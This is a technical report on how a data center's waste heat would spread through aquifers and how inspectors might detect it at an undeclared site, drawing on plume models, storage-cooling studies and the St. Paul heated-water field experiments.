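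In fractured rock, water may occupy only 1% of the volume. At the same Darcy flux, it would flow through the cracks at 10 metres a day, but the heat would still advance about 60 metres a year on average, as long as it had time to spread into the rock between the cracks. Heat takes about 12 days to spread through one metre of rock and about three years to spread through 10 metres. If the cracks are 20 metres apart, heat therefore takes about three years to reach the middle of each block, and during those first years some of it can travel well ahead of the average.

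Karst is limestone in which water has dissolved open channels. Water can travel hundreds of metres a day or more through these channels, and the walls take up little heat once they have warmed. For example, if a channel 2 metres across and 5 kilometres long carried all the warm water from a 10 MW site, its walls would be absorbing about 4% of the heat after one year, by conduction alone. The rest would come out at the far end, possibly within days of leaving the data center. Darcy's law and the 60-metre figure do not apply to such a channel.

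### Formulas, simulations and neural networks

Regulators often need a quick estimate of where a plume will go. The German state of Baden-Württemberg recommends a formula known as the linear advective model, which gives the warming at a point x metres downstream and y metres to the side:

warming = [Q × ΔT ÷ (4 × n × b × v × √(π × α_T))] × exp[(x − r) ÷ (2 × α_L)] × (1 ÷ √r) × erfc[(r − v × t ÷ R) ÷ (2 × √(v × α_L × t ÷ R))]

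with r = √(x² + y² × α_L ÷ α_T)

ΔT is the temperature rise of the injected water, n is the porosity and v is the speed of the water in the pores. R is now the retardation factor, 2.4 in the example, and α_L and α_T are the dispersivities along and across the flow. The first bracket compares the injected heat with the natural flow. The exponential keeps the heat close to a line downstream of the well, and 1 ÷ √r makes the warming fade with distance as the plume widens. The function erfc falls smoothly from near two behind the warm front to near zero ahead of it.

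The state's guideline limits the formula to systems that use less than 45,000 kilowatt-hours a year in groundwater moving faster than 1 metre a day. A 10 MW data center would release almost 2,000 times that much energy each year. With the largest dispersivity used by Pophillat and colleagues, the formula predicts that water 1 kilometre downstream of the 10 MW site would be 470 degrees above normal, even though the injected water is only 10 degrees above normal. The formula treats the well as a thin line of heat and leaves out the outward push of the injected water, which would spread the heat sideways.

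Pophillat and colleagues compared this formula and two others with full simulations. At a water speed of 1 metre a day, the linear formula estimated the length of the zone warmed by at least 1 degree to within about 11%, but underestimated its width by 25% to 65%. At 10 metres a day, it overestimated the length by up to 65% when the simulation included heat loss above and below. A second formula, which represents the source as a wide strip, estimated the width better at the lower speed. The third, for still groundwater, was accurate to within 3%.

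For a data center, the still-water formula may be the most useful of these, because the injection outpaces the natural flow for many years. It gives a radius of about 630 metres for the 10 MW plume after five years, roughly midway between the upstream and downstream distances calculated above. But the tests covered heat loads of only 13 to 84 kilowatts, so using the formula at 10 MW is an extrapolation and must be checked against measured plumes, such as those in Perth and Winnipeg.

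All three formulas, like the earlier one for breakthrough, assume uniform ground. The linear one extends the plume in a straight line, using the speed and direction of the water at the injection well. But groundwater bends around clay and carries the heat with it. *A Deep Learning Approach for Thermal Plume Prediction of Groundwater Heat Pumps* (Leiteritz, Davis and colleagues, 2022) found that the linear formula could misplace the end of a plume by more than 10 metres in a simulated area only 128 metres across. The error can grow with distance. *Resolving Extreme Data Scarcity by Explicit Physics Integration* (Pelzer, Verburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that a small change in permeability can send a plume around the other side of a clay lens.

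Numerical simulations handle uneven ground by dividing it into small cells and solving the heat equation in each. They are the most accurate option if the map of the ground is right, but they are slow. Pelzer and colleagues' simulations of 100 heat pumps under a 12.8-kilometre square with Munich's permeabilities took an average of 58 hours each. Each run covered 27.5 years to let the plumes settle into a nearly steady shape.

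Several groups have trained neural networks to imitate such simulations. Davis, Leiteritz and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning based surrogate modeling for thermal plume prediction*, trained theirs on 650 simulations and tested it on 150 more. In their preferred version, the largest error in the temperature map exceeded 1 degree in 65 of those tests. That is a large error because the injected water was only 5 degrees above normal, but it often affected just a few cells near the well. Some predicted plumes cut across the direction of flow.

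Pelzer and colleagues got better results by giving the network less to learn. One network estimates the flow, an ordinary solver traces the paths of the water, and a second network widens those paths into plumes. The method ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation, with an average error of 0.09 degrees on its synthetic test case. However, it handles only two-dimensional plumes that have stopped changing, and it assumes that the heat has little effect on the flow. A large, young plume of buoyant water meets none of these conditions.

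The networks' training data also came from small systems. Davis and colleagues' network models a single pump injecting about 1 kilowatt of heat, a ten-thousandth of the smaller data center's output. For a suspected site, a verifier would do better to run a few slow simulations with different maps of the ground. Errors in the predicted path matter most when the plume is narrow enough for a test well to miss entirely, which is much less likely if the plume is more than a kilometre across.

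### Conduction to the surface

Directly above the plume, heat has to pass through the overlying ground by conduction. The time this takes depends on the square of the depth:

characteristic time = L² ÷ κ

The characteristic time for heat to diffuse from a warm aquifer to the surface is L²/κ, where L is the depth to the top of the aquifer and κ is the thermal diffusivity, the conductivity divided by the volumetric heat capacity. For damp rock and sediment, κ is about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second, which gives a characteristic time of about 80 years from a depth of 50 metres and almost 8,000 years from 500 metres.

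By these times, the heat flow at the surface has nearly reached its final level, but some heat arrives earlier. If the top of the aquifer is at 50 metres and stays 10 degrees above normal, the surface flow reaches about 9% of its final level after five years, half after 11 years and over 80% after 20 years. At 500 metres, the flow takes about 1,100 years to reach half its final level. Conduction can therefore affect the surface within the life of a data center if the aquifer is at 50 metres, but not if it is at 500 metres.

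The final flow is small in either case:

heat flow = λ × ΔT ÷ L

Groundwater warmed by 10 degrees at a depth of 50 metres would send 0.5 watts per square metre to the surface (2.5 × 10 ÷ 50). Sunlight delivers roughly 185 watts per square metre to the ground, averaged over day and night and over the whole planet, about 370 times as much. With the same warming at 500 metres, the flow would be 0.05 watts per square metre, slightly less than the heat that normally rises from the Earth's interior.

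The surface warms until it loses the extra heat to the air and sky as fast as it arrives. Open ground typically loses 10 to 20 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, so half a watt per square metre would warm it by 0.025 to 0.05 degrees. Even groundwater 30 degrees warmer than normal would warm the surface by no more than about 0.15 degrees. In an unconfined aquifer, rain weakens the signal further because the water that seeps down carries heat with it. If 300 millimetres a year reached the aquifer in the first example, the final heat flow at the surface would fall by about a third.

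*Analytical simulation of groundwater flow and land surface effects on thermal plumes* (Rivera, Blum and Bayer, 2015) found that changes in land use could mask the temperature patterns left by underground heat exchangers. A new car park or a cleared wood above an aquifer could therefore make a heat plume harder to detect, even with thermometers in wells.

Shallow groundwater is an exception. If the water table is 5 metres down and the water warms by 30 degrees, the heat flow would reach 15 watts per square metre in about a year and warm the surface by about 1 degree. Dry soil conducts perhaps half as well or less, which would reduce both figures in proportion. Such a plume might still be noticeable on a winter night, but one at 50 metres almost certainly would not be.

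Conduction also limits the size of a plume in still groundwater. At half a watt per square metre, 20 square kilometres of ground would release 10 MW. Some of the plume's water would probably escape by a faster route long before the plume grew that large.

### Springs, rivers, faults and leaking wells

Flowing groundwater carries heat with it, so the heat can reach the surface without slow conduction through the ground. Most groundwater eventually flows out into springs, streams, lakes or the sea. In a synthetic watershed published by the United States Geological Survey (USGS, 2023) to test heat-transport software, water and heat enter through the soil and leave where groundwater discharges into surface water. A spring 1 kilometre downstream of the example site would begin to warm after about 16 years under natural flow alone. If a 10 MW injection field added to that flow, the warm front could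 arrive in six or seven years.

By then the warm water has usually mixed with cooler water. If all the heat arrives, rearranging the earlier formula for the pumped flow gives the warming of the mixture:

warming = P ÷ (c × Q_total)

Here Q_total is the total flow of the spring or river. Ten megawatts would warm a very large spring of 1 cubic metre per second by 2.4 degrees, a river of 10 cubic metres per second by 0.24 degrees, and a river of 100 cubic metres per second by 0.024 degrees. A 150 MW site would warm the larger river by 0.36 degrees. Pelzer and colleagues take 0.1 degrees as the precision of a groundwater temperature measurement, so in principle an instrument could register several of these changes. In a river, however, weather causes much larger changes from day to day.

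A small spring may collect only part of the plume, and its warming then depends on the share of its water that comes from the plume. If that share is a quarter and the plume water is 10 degrees warmer than normal, the spring warms by 2.5 degrees, whatever its flow. Spring water normally stays at almost the same temperature all year, so this warming would be much easier to notice than the same heat in a river. Groundwater seeping through a riverbed is also warmest just before it mixes with the stream. The best place to look for heat from an undeclared site is therefore where the groundwater discharges.

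Warm water can rise along faults where broken rock cuts through the confining layers. An upward flow of only about 40 centimetres a year from a depth of 50 metres, or 4 centimetres a year from 500 metres, is enough to carry more heat than conduction. At a flow of 0.1 metres a day, heat would rise 500 metres in about eight years, though the rock on both sides would absorb some of it on the way. The water needs enough pressure to rise, and injection adds to that pressure. Many faults contain crushed clay that blocks the flow, so a mapped fault does not necessarily leak.

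An old well with cracked cement or a corroded casing is an even more direct route. A leak of 1 litre per second from a shallow plume that is 10 degrees too warm would carry 42 kilowatts of heat, as much as conduction would bring up from a depth of 50 metres through 8 hectares of ground. The warm water would rise 50 metres through a pipe 20 centimetres across in less than an hour. A well can also connect two aquifers underground without leaking at the surface. The simulator in *A new groundwater energy transport model* can represent heat moving through such wells, as well as through streams and lakes, so modellers can include known wells, but forgotten ones are harder to account for.

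### After the computers stop

Once the pumps stop, the heat can leave only by natural flow and conduction, and the oil industry has seen how slowly this happens. Engineers at the Magnus field in the North Sea drilled a well near one that had injected cold seawater until about nine months earlier. The rock was still far below its original temperature, to their apparent surprise. Masters, Fishlock and colleagues, in *Persistence of Temperature Effects from Sea Water Injection*, showed that ordinary conduction explained it. Cold rock warming up and warm rock cooling down obey the same equation, so their result also applies to a data center's plume:

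share of the temperature change remaining = erf[h ÷ (2 × √(κ × t))]

In this formula, h is half the aquifer's thickness, t is the time since shutdown, and erf is 1 minus erfc. The formula gives the excess temperature at mid-height in the aquifer when there is no natural flow. For an aquifer 50 metres thick that starts 10 degrees above its natural temperature, the excess is 6.9 degrees after ten years, 3.5 after fifty and 2.5 after a hundred. If the top of the aquifer is only 50 metres below the surface, the excess after a hundred years is about 2 degrees. The formula also assumes that the neighbouring layers start at their natural temperature. In practice they would already be warm, so the aquifer would cool more slowly.

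Thicker layers take much longer to return to their original temperature. In calculations by Masters and colleagues, the middle of a 3-metre layer recovered 85% of its original temperature in about a year, but a 30-metre layer took a century. Their simulations included ten years of injection that cooled the rock by up to 72 degrees. In a layer 152 metres thick, the rock 400 metres from the well was still 20 degrees below its original temperature a hundred years later.

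Natural groundwater flow moves the warm zone without quickly dispersing it. Suppose the 10 MW site in the example gravel closed after five years. Unwarmed groundwater would reach the injection wells about seven years later, and the temperature there would soon be close to normal. By then, the centre of the warm zone would have moved more than 400 metres downstream, so an inspector would have to drill in that direction or look for springs along the way. In an aquifer whose water moves only 25 metres a year, the heat would travel about 10 metres a year and remain near the site for decades.

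A thorough survey could show how much the site had run. Multiplying the volume of the warm zone by its temperature rise and volumetric heat capacity gives the total heat, about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ joules for 10 MW over five years. Running at 50 MW for one year would give the same total, but measuring how far heat had spread into the rock above the aquifer would help to distinguish the two, because it penetrates about 11 metres in the first year and 25 metres in five. The survey would need many boreholes and a good record of natural temperatures, and it could not show whether the heat came from computers or a factory.

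## Computer simulations of aquifer cooling for data centers

Engineers have modelled underground cooling for data centers of 5 to 1,000 MW. Nearly all of this work concerns seasonal storage, so the heat still leaves through fans that an analyst could see, but some months later. In the most detailed study, about 99% of a year's heat ends up in the outside air unless a building uses some of it.

### A 5 MW design in Colorado

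*Techno-economic performance of reservoir thermal energy storage for data center cooling system* (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for an underground store serving a 5 MW data center in Golden, Colorado, and simulates 20 years of its operation. At 1 kW per chip, such a site would run about 5,000 H100-equivalents, half as many as the smaller reference case. The design was based on a supercomputing building at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies. That building has no underground store and releases its heat through outdoor equipment, including cooling towers.

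The simulated system has two cold wells and two warm wells, each 275 metres deep. They reach the Arapahoe aquifer, a layer of conglomerate (gravel cemented into rock) that is 105 metres thick in the model and lies between nearly impermeable shales. In hot weather, pumps lift water at about 17.5°C from the cold wells. The water absorbs heat from the data center through a heat exchanger and enters the warm wells at 31°C. At the full rate of 46 kilograms per second in each pair of wells, the two pairs absorb all 5 MW of the data center's heat.

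The outdoor temperature determines how much heat goes underground. Above 34°C the wells take all of it, but Golden is that hot for only 12 hours in the modelled year. For another 4,202 hours the air is between 10 and 34°C, and the dry coolers release an average of 3.2 MW while the ground takes the other 1.8 MW. For the remaining 4,546 hours the air is colder than 10°C, and the dry coolers release all 5 MW from the computers. They also cool water from the warm wells, and the pumps return this water to the cold wells for the following summer.

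In the simulation, the store supplied the planned cooling for all 20 years, and the warm zones never reached the cold wells. Water drawn from the warm wells in winter settled at 29.5°C, only 1.5 degrees cooler than the injected water. The pressure difference between the warm and cold wells peaked at about 20 bar, which implies a rise of roughly 10 bar at the injection wells. The earlier pressure formula gives a similar rise of about 8 bar for wells 300 metres apart. The weight of the overlying rock sets a limit of about 25 bar at the top of this aquifer in the most favourable case. Oh and colleagues warn that higher flows could fracture the rock or cause earthquakes.

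Ordinary operators would have good financial reasons to build such a system, so wells beside a data center are not in themselves a sign of concealment. Oh and colleagues estimate a cost of $5.70 per megawatt-hour of cooling, compared with $15 for a design that uses chillers instead of the store. At their drilling price of $200 per metre, the four wells would cost only $220,000.

### Where a year's heat goes

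The computers in this design release 43,800 megawatt-hours of heat a year. Oh and colleagues also modelled a second version, in which the building's water heating uses some of the heat. The table shows where the heat goes in each version, in megawatt-hours per year, calculated by multiplying the average loads by the hours.

| | Storage and dry coolers | Storage, dry coolers and water heating |
|---|---|---|
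| Straight to the outside air | 36,200 | 25,800 |
| Into the ground in warmer weather | 7,600 | 7,200 |
| Out of the ground in winter, then to the outside air | 7,300 | 4,500 |
| Used for water heating | 0 | 10,800 |
| Left in the ground | about 350 | about 2,700 |

In the first version, only 17% of the heat goes underground, and nearly all of that comes out again within the year. The 350 megawatt-hours left underground is smaller than the possible rounding error in the published averages, so the store may release as much heat as it takes in.

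The dry coolers release the most heat in winter, averaging 6.6 MW. When recharging is fastest, they release up to 10.1 MW, about twice the heat that the computers produce. They release 3.2 MW in milder weather and nothing in the 12 hottest hours of the year. A thermal image would therefore have the best chance of showing such a site on a cold night and could miss it on a summer afternoon.

The store replaces the chillers, which cuts peak power for cooling on the hottest days from 2.1 MW to 0.2 MW. Oh and colleagues also expect the dry coolers to cost less than in the design with chillers. An analyst would see less equipment than at an ordinary site of the same size, but still enough fans to release the whole year's heat.

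In the second version, water heating uses a quarter of the heat and the dry coolers release 69%. The remaining 6% stays in the ground because the dry coolers recharge the store less than in the first version. The simulated cold wells began to warm slightly after ten years, which fits this imbalance. Oh and colleagues suggest correcting the imbalance with more cold water in winter or a larger reservoir. Over 20 years, the leftover heat would equal what a 10 MW site with one-way cooling puts into the ground in about seven months.

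### Larger designs in Texas and Virginia

*Addressing Data Center Cooling Needs* (2023), an earlier conference paper by Zhang and colleagues, examines a larger load in Houston, Texas, which they chose as a typical location for cryptocurrency mining. Using Houston's climate data, it concludes that a store combined with dry coolers could reliably cool a 30 MW data center operating at 27°C. The heat would again leave through the coolers' fans. Houston is much warmer than Golden, but Winick and colleagues' temperature chart for Texas cities shows frequent cool weather from about October to May, when an operator could recharge a store.

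The project's final report, *Data Centers and Subsurface Thermal Energy Storage*, by Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), covers the Colorado and Texas sites and a third in Virginia. Halusker (2025), in *NLR Analysis Identifies Reservoir Thermal Energy Storage as a Solution*, gives the Virginia load as 70 MW, a little under half of the larger reference case. Zhang and colleagues found all three systems feasible for at least 20 years. They write that an attractive project needs a thick, permeable, shallow formation whose water is unfit to drink, and a free or cheap source of cooling to recharge the store, such as dry coolers in a mild climate or chillers when electricity is very cheap. All three sites therefore depend on cooling equipment at the surface.

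The 100 MW example from Winick and colleagues, which also releases its heat through a dry cooler, calculates electricity costs and does not simulate a reservoir. On a mild spring day, cooling the site for one hour takes 20 megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs $200 at $10 per megawatt-hour. At the 2024 summer peak in Texas, when the price reached $5,000 per megawatt-hour, an hour of cooling would have cost $250,000. These studies are mostly about when to use electricity because prices vary so much.

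Halloran and colleagues simulated the largest load, 1,000 MW, to study how storage in northern Virginia would affect the cost of the power grid. Their model represents the store as a simple tank that loses no heat, with water at 40°C on the warm side and 30°C on the cold side. Dry coolers and chillers charge it. The model does not include permeability, groundwater flow or individual wells. At a temperature difference of 10 degrees and 50 litres a second per well, a real system of this size would need about 480 injection wells and as many extraction wells.

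Halloran and colleagues tested stores that could cool the site for 4 to 2,000 hours. Almost all of the savings came with the first 12 hours of capacity. In an aquifer 50 metres thick, a 12-hour store would warm 0.035 square kilometres, or a circle about 5 metres in radius around each injection well. The operator would still have to drill nearly a thousand wells to fill and empty it quickly enough. Even the 2,000-hour store would hold less than a quarter of the heat the site produces in a year.

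The project's completed study, *Project Phase 1 Report* (2026), also models 1,000 MW of heat, in Maricopa County, Arizona, and Loudoun County, Virginia. Its stores range from 4 to more than 1,000 gigawatt-hours. A full 1,000 gigawatt-hour store would cool the site for about six weeks. In cold weather the dry coolers work alone and need as little as 10 MW of electricity, but without a store, the dry coolers and chillers together can need 300 MW on hot summer days. In *Computing Facilities Can Save Big and Keep Cool by Looking Underground*, Bersine (2026) explains that the ordinary cooling system uses its spare capacity to recharge the store. In *Geological Thermal Energy Storage (GeoTES) for Seasonal Dispatching*, Zhu (2025), who leads the project, likewise describes the surface equipment as having "abundant capacity" in winter.

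Some of the large capacity figures for underground storage refer to much hotter systems. Zhu mentions a cube of rock 270 metres on each side that could supply 1,000 MW of heat for more than 1,300 hours (about 54 days). That would require a temperature change of 80 to 95 degrees, using the heat capacities given earlier. With a change of 10 degrees, the same cube could supply that much power for only about six days.

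### The Illinois proposal

Pandey, Stumpf and Lin of the University of Illinois propose shallower aquifer storage in a paper for the journal *Groundwater*. Their proposal is general rather than a design for one building. The National Ground Water Association's *New research points to groundwater as tool for cooling data centers* (2026) summarises the paper. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team looking to tap underground ‘thermal batteries’ to cool AI Data centers* describes the usual seasonal cycle, in which groundwater starts at about 13°C and stored heat warms buildings in winter.

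This plan could avoid large fans if enough buildings took the heat. If each home needs 15 megawatt-hours of heat a year, a 10 MW data center would have to supply about 5,800 homes, and a 150 MW site about 88,000. The homes would need most of that heat in winter, so the store would have to hold several months of the computers' heat. Such a network would have thousands of customers and pipes under many streets, which would make the data center hard to keep secret. With fewer customers, the operator would have to release the surplus heat to the air or leave it in the ground.

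The proposal emphasises that Illinois has hot summers, cold winters and productive aquifers. It describes the main obstacle as financial, because the systems cost more to build and less to run, but investors often judge projects over 5 to 10 years rather than the 20 to 40 years the equipment lasts. It also suggests deep salty aquifers, contaminated groundwater and flooded mines as alternatives to drinking water. An undeclared site could in principle use such water too, though the same heat balance would apply.

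### When a store becomes a disposal system

Storage and disposal can use the same wells. If the operator never recharges the store, the heat accumulates and the wells become a one-way disposal system.

Given the rock properties used by Oh and colleagues, one summer's heat from a 5 MW data center warms about 6,400 square metres of the Arapahoe aquifer, slightly less than a football pitch. If all the data center's heat went into the ground for 20 years and stayed in the aquifer, it would warm 0.73 square kilometres, about 115 times the area. A simulation of 20 years of successful storage therefore does not show that the same site could dispose of its heat for 20 years.

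A system built for storage might cool the computers without any fans for a few years, if the wells tolerated continuous full flow. Oh and colleagues' pipe lengths suggest that the warm and cold wells are about 300 metres apart. At full flow all year, the earlier formula gives a first return of warm water after five years if the two pairs of wells are independent, or two and a half years if they behave like one large pair. An inspector could detect this by comparing the heat put into the ground in summer with the heat taken out in winter.

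Storage and disposal also need different aquifers. In the productive gravel from the earlier example, heat drifts about 30 metres in six months. The warm zone that forms in summer around each of Oh and colleagues' warm wells has a radius of only about 32 metres, so much of it would move out of reach before the winter recharge. That would be a serious loss for a storage system, but it would help a disposal system by keeping heat from building up at the wells. Designers of reservoir storage look for slow-moving water, so their results are of little use for predicting how disposal would work in faster aquifers.

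### Assumptions about the ground

Oh and colleagues gave the Arapahoe aquifer a uniform horizontal permeability of 6.5 × 10⁻¹³ square metres. This is at least 15 times lower than the range that Birdsell and colleagues consider typical for shallow storage, though the aquifer's thickness partly makes up for it. Oh and colleagues started the simulation with the groundwater at rest and no regional hydraulic gradient, so no natural flow carries the heat away. They also assumed that the wells never clog and that the shales above and below let almost no water through.

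To test the effect of uneven rock, Oh and colleagues also divided the aquifer into seven layers with randomly chosen permeabilities and the same average. This noticeably changed the shape of the warm zone after the first summer, but hardly changed the average temperatures and pressures at the wells. The shape would matter more to a verifier trying to find the warm zone with a borehole than to an operator who cares only about the water coming out of the wells. These comparisons covered only two years of operation. For the 20-year run, they used a two-dimensional model that leaves out how warm water tends to rise and how heat escapes into the neighbouring shales.

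These simplifications matter less for storage than for disposal. A storage system sends heat into the ground for a few months and then recovers most of it, so slow losses have little time to add up. In a disposal system, the heat would keep spreading for years, and the omitted processes would help determine where it went and whether it reached a spring or a shallow well. Halloran and colleagues go further and assume the store loses no heat. They support this with a national assessment by Pepin and colleagues (2021), which found that cold stores in several American regions would recover 96.3% to 99.3% of their energy after five years.

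USGS's *SUTRA hydrogeologic models of Geologic Thermal Energy Storage (GeoTES)* (2025) contains more detailed models of the ground. Its sixteen five-year simulations cover shallow and deep storage in eight American metropolitan areas, including Chicago and Decatur, Illinois. They simulate the flow of water and heat through layered ground in three dimensions. They are meant to support general studies of storage costs, so they do not show how the same ground would respond to a data center's constant heat.

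### Checks against real systems, and the gap to 150 MW

Oh and colleagues compared their models with one another but did not compare the 20-year forecast with measurements from a built store. Other researchers have tested the simulation software on problems of heat and water flow. Bersine reports that the US Department of Energy has started a three-year programme to develop commercial-scale demonstration sites, so a test at that scale is still to come. The nearest working comparison is a supercomputer in Perth, Australia, that uses groundwater for cooling.

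The loads in these studies' titles and summaries also overstate the heat the ground would have to absorb. Averaged over the year, Oh and colleagues' 5 MW data center puts only 0.87 MW into the aquifer. Even in the version with water heating, only about 0.3 MW stays there, about 1/500 of what a 150 MW site would need to dispose of. The Texas and Virginia designs have larger loads, but they also take the heat back out.

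Copying the Colorado design 30 times would give 150 MW of cooling with 120 wells, but the pressure increases would add up. With 60 injection wells and 60 extraction wells in two separate groups, arranged as in the earlier 150 MW estimate, continuous full flow would raise the pressure in the Arapahoe aquifer by about 70 bar, compared with a most favourable limit of about 25 bar. Alternating injection and extraction wells would reduce the pressure but cause earlier breakthrough. A 150 MW disposal system would therefore need a much more permeable aquifer or wells spread over a far larger area.

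## Field experiments with heated water in aquifers

In the 1980s, the University of Minnesota pumped hot water into a sandstone aquifer beneath its St. Paul campus and measured where the heat went. The experiments put 5 to 8 MW of heat into the ground, close to the smaller reference case, though only for days or weeks at a time. The water was up to about 100 degrees warmer than the aquifer, so one well carried all the heat at 18 litres a second. A 10 MW data center with a temperature rise of 10 degrees would need 13 times that flow. The results are therefore more useful for judging how heat and minerals behave than how much water a formation can take.

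### The wells and the rock

Miller and Delin (2002), in *Cyclic Injection, Storage, and Withdrawal of Heated Water in a Sandstone Aquifer*, date the first American demonstration project for aquifer heat storage to 1976. The University of Minnesota project began in 1980 and aimed to store heat from the campus steam plant for later use in buildings. Walton, Hoyer and colleagues (1991), in *The University of Minnesota Aquifer Thermal Energy Storage (ATES) Field Test Facility*, describe a 5 MW test system meant to provide design data for a 20 MW one. Changes to the programme ended the plan for the larger system.

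The aquifer lies between 183 and 245 metres down and is naturally about 11°C. It consists of two sandstones separated by 25 metres of silty, nearly impermeable rock. The upper sandstone, part of the Franconia Formation, is 14 metres thick. The lower one, made up of the Ironton and Galesville Sandstones, is 21 metres thick and lets water through more easily. The researchers chose this aquifer partly because few people in the area used its water.

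The team drilled two wells about 250 metres apart, both open to the two sandstones. To store heat, they pumped water from the source well, heated it with steam and injected it into the storage well. The pressure at that depth kept the water liquid above 100°C. To recover the heat, they reversed the flow and cooled the water in a radiator. Monitoring wells at 7 and 14 metres from the storage well each held up to 12 temperature sensors. For the longer tests, the team added another well 30.5 metres away, close to where they expected the warm zone to end.

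The four short cycles ran from November 1982 to December 1983. A later part of *Cyclic Injection, Storage, and Withdrawal* (Delin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2002) covers two long cycles, which began in November 1984 and October 1986. In every cycle, the team pumped out about as much water as it had put in.

| Cycle | Injection (days) | Storage (days) | Average temperature injected (°C) | Average temperature recovered (°C) | Heat recovered |
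|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short 1 | 5 | 13 | 89 | 59 | 59% |
| Short 2 | 8 | 90 | 97 | 55 | 46% |
| Short 3 | 8 | 10 | 106 | 81 | 62% |
| Short 4 | 8 | 10 | 115 | 89 | 58% |
| Long 1 | 59 | 61 | 109 | 75 | 62% |
| Long 2 | 59 | 59 | 118 | 85 | 62% |

The second short cycle recovered the least because a pump failed and the water stayed underground for 90 days instead of the planned eight. The long cycles recovered more despite about two months of storage, probably because they injected far more water. A larger body of hot water has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its heat to the surrounding rock.

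These percentages also depend on the starting temperature above which heat is counted. The water from the source well was warmer in each short cycle, and by the fourth it was at 53°C before heating. Walton and colleagues calculate that the fourth cycle recovered 58% of the heat added above that temperature, but 75% of the heat above the aquifer's natural temperature. The second figure matters for disposal, because a verifier would look for any warming above the natural state. On that basis, the long cycles left about a third of their heat in the ground. When the first long cycle ended, the two sandstones around the monitoring wells were still at about 40 to 45°C.

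### Why the storage well clogged

The first attempt to inject hot water, in May 1982, failed after about two days. Water at the aquifer's natural temperature had gone into the same well for eight days without trouble. When the team raised the temperature to just over 80°C, the pressure at first fell because hot water is less viscous. It then climbed past the highest value of the earlier test, and the team stopped injecting. Calcium carbonate, the mineral in kettle scale, had formed in the pipes and the well.

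Groundwater that has spent a long time in contact with carbonate rock usually holds as much dissolved calcium carbonate as it can. Most minerals dissolve better in hot water, but carbonates dissolve less well. Heating also drives carbon dioxide out of solution, which pushes this reaction to the right:

Ca²⁺ + 2 HCO₃⁻ → CaCO₃ + CO₂ + H₂O

Dissolved calcium and bicarbonate turn into solid calcium carbonate, carbon dioxide and water. The groundwater at St. Paul was already saturated with carbonates, so heating it was enough to form scale, even though its mineral content, about 235 milligrams of dissolved solids per litre, was not unusually high.

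The team dissolved the scale in the well with acid and pumped the well clean. Injecting cold water still took about 0.35 bar more pressure than before the accident, a difference Miller and Delin did not consider significant. The state's permit prohibited chemical additives, so the researchers passed the heated water through tanks of crushed limestone. The excess carbonate settled on the limestone instead of in the well.

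This protected the well but not the heat exchanger, which came before the tanks. After about 40 hours of operation each time, the team had to stop for 8 to 15 hours to clean the exchanger with acid and replace the limestone. A data center could not interrupt its cooling for that long, so its operator would need spare heat exchangers and filters to switch to.

For the long cycles, the team installed a water softener to remove calcium before the water reached the heat exchanger. This solved most of the problem. Injection still stopped eight times in the first long cycle and five times in the second, because of softener faults, frozen valves and other repairs. The 59 days of injection took 76 calendar days in the first cycle and 65 in the second. Delin and colleagues found no sign of significant clogging in the aquifer.

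Judging by Bakema and colleagues' Dutch records, mineral scale should be much less of a problem at data-center temperatures. A site that warmed groundwater from 10 to 20°C probably would not need a water softener. At 40 or 45°C, the need for one would depend on the local water chemistry.

The operator of a softener would also need a regular supply of salt, because the common type swaps calcium for sodium and has to be flushed with salt water. If the groundwater contained the equivalent of 200 milligrams of calcium carbonate per litre and the softener removed all of it, a 10 MW site heating the water by 30 degrees would use at least 1.6 tonnes of salt a day, and a 150 MW site at least 24 tonnes. The salt deliveries and the waste brine would be further signs an inspector could check.

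Wells can also clog for other reasons. During the short cycles, the sandstone at one depth near the storage well warmed quickly at the start of each injection, then stayed at the same temperature or cooled slightly while hot water was still going in. Miller and Delin suspect that loose sand grains had jammed in the pores there, perhaps along with carbonate that had passed the filter. Air bubbles had clogged the injection well during earlier tests with cold water. Neither problem requires very hot water, so both could affect a data center.

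### How the heat spread

In the first long cycle, heat first reached the monitoring well 30.5 metres away after 7 to 12 days in the Ironton and Galesville Sandstones and after 40 to 55 days in the upper Franconia.

The permeabilities in Delin and colleagues' model imply that the Ironton Sandstone received about 60% of the injected water. At that rate, a sharp warm front would have needed about four weeks to travel 30 metres through it. The first warming arrived in a quarter of that time, because the front blurs and some of the water moves ahead of it. For the same reason, the water at an extraction well could begin to warm much earlier than the breakthrough time given by the earlier formula, although the first change would be small.

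The same calculation gives a distance of about 45 metres from the storage well to the front in the Ironton Sandstone at the end of injection, and 35 metres in the upper Franconia. Both distances are beyond the site's outermost sensors, so the team did not measure the full extent of the warm zone.

Temperature depended on both distance and direction from the storage well. At the surface, two of the monitoring wells were both 14 metres from the storage well, yet the upper Franconia was 10 to 75 degrees cooler in one than in the other. This was partly because the boreholes were not quite vertical, so at depth one was 16 metres away and the other 19. The sandstones also conduct water better in some directions than in others. According to Walton and colleagues, water flows most easily along a northwest-southeast line in the Ironton and Galesville Sandstones but along a northeast-southwest line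 in the Franconia. An inspector with a single borehole could therefore badly misjudge the size of a warm zone.

The storage well carried heat between the sandstones, as a forgotten well could between two aquifers. Whenever the pumps were off, water flowed down the well from the upper sandstone into the lower one. The team confirmed this with a flow meter.

### Why the hot water barely rose

Water at 109°C is about 5% lighter than water at 11°C, roughly 30 times the difference between water at 20°C and 10°C. As the hot water rises, the warm front tilts. Auburn University's trials near Mobile, Alabama, are a well-known example. At St. Paul, the tilt was small even after 90 days of storage, and smaller than the team's earlier modelling had suggested.

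Miller and Delin attribute this mainly to thin, continuous bands of silt, shale and clay that block vertical flow, and to the short storage periods. They add that the sensors may have been too far apart to show a slight tilt.

The result therefore applies to finely layered rock and may not hold for clean gravel. In the St. Paul model, the Ironton Sandstone has a vertical hydraulic conductivity of 0.38 metres a day, compared with about 5 metres a day for the example gravel used earlier. Water at 40°C could rise through that gravel at up to about 25 metres a year and reach the top of a 50-metre aquifer within a few years.

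### Predicted and measured temperatures

The US Geological Survey simulated all six cycles with a three-dimensional model of water and heat flow. The modelled share of heat recovered was within 4 percentage points of the measured share in every cycle. The modelled temperature of the last water pumped out was within 2 degrees in four cycles and about 4 degrees too high in the other two.

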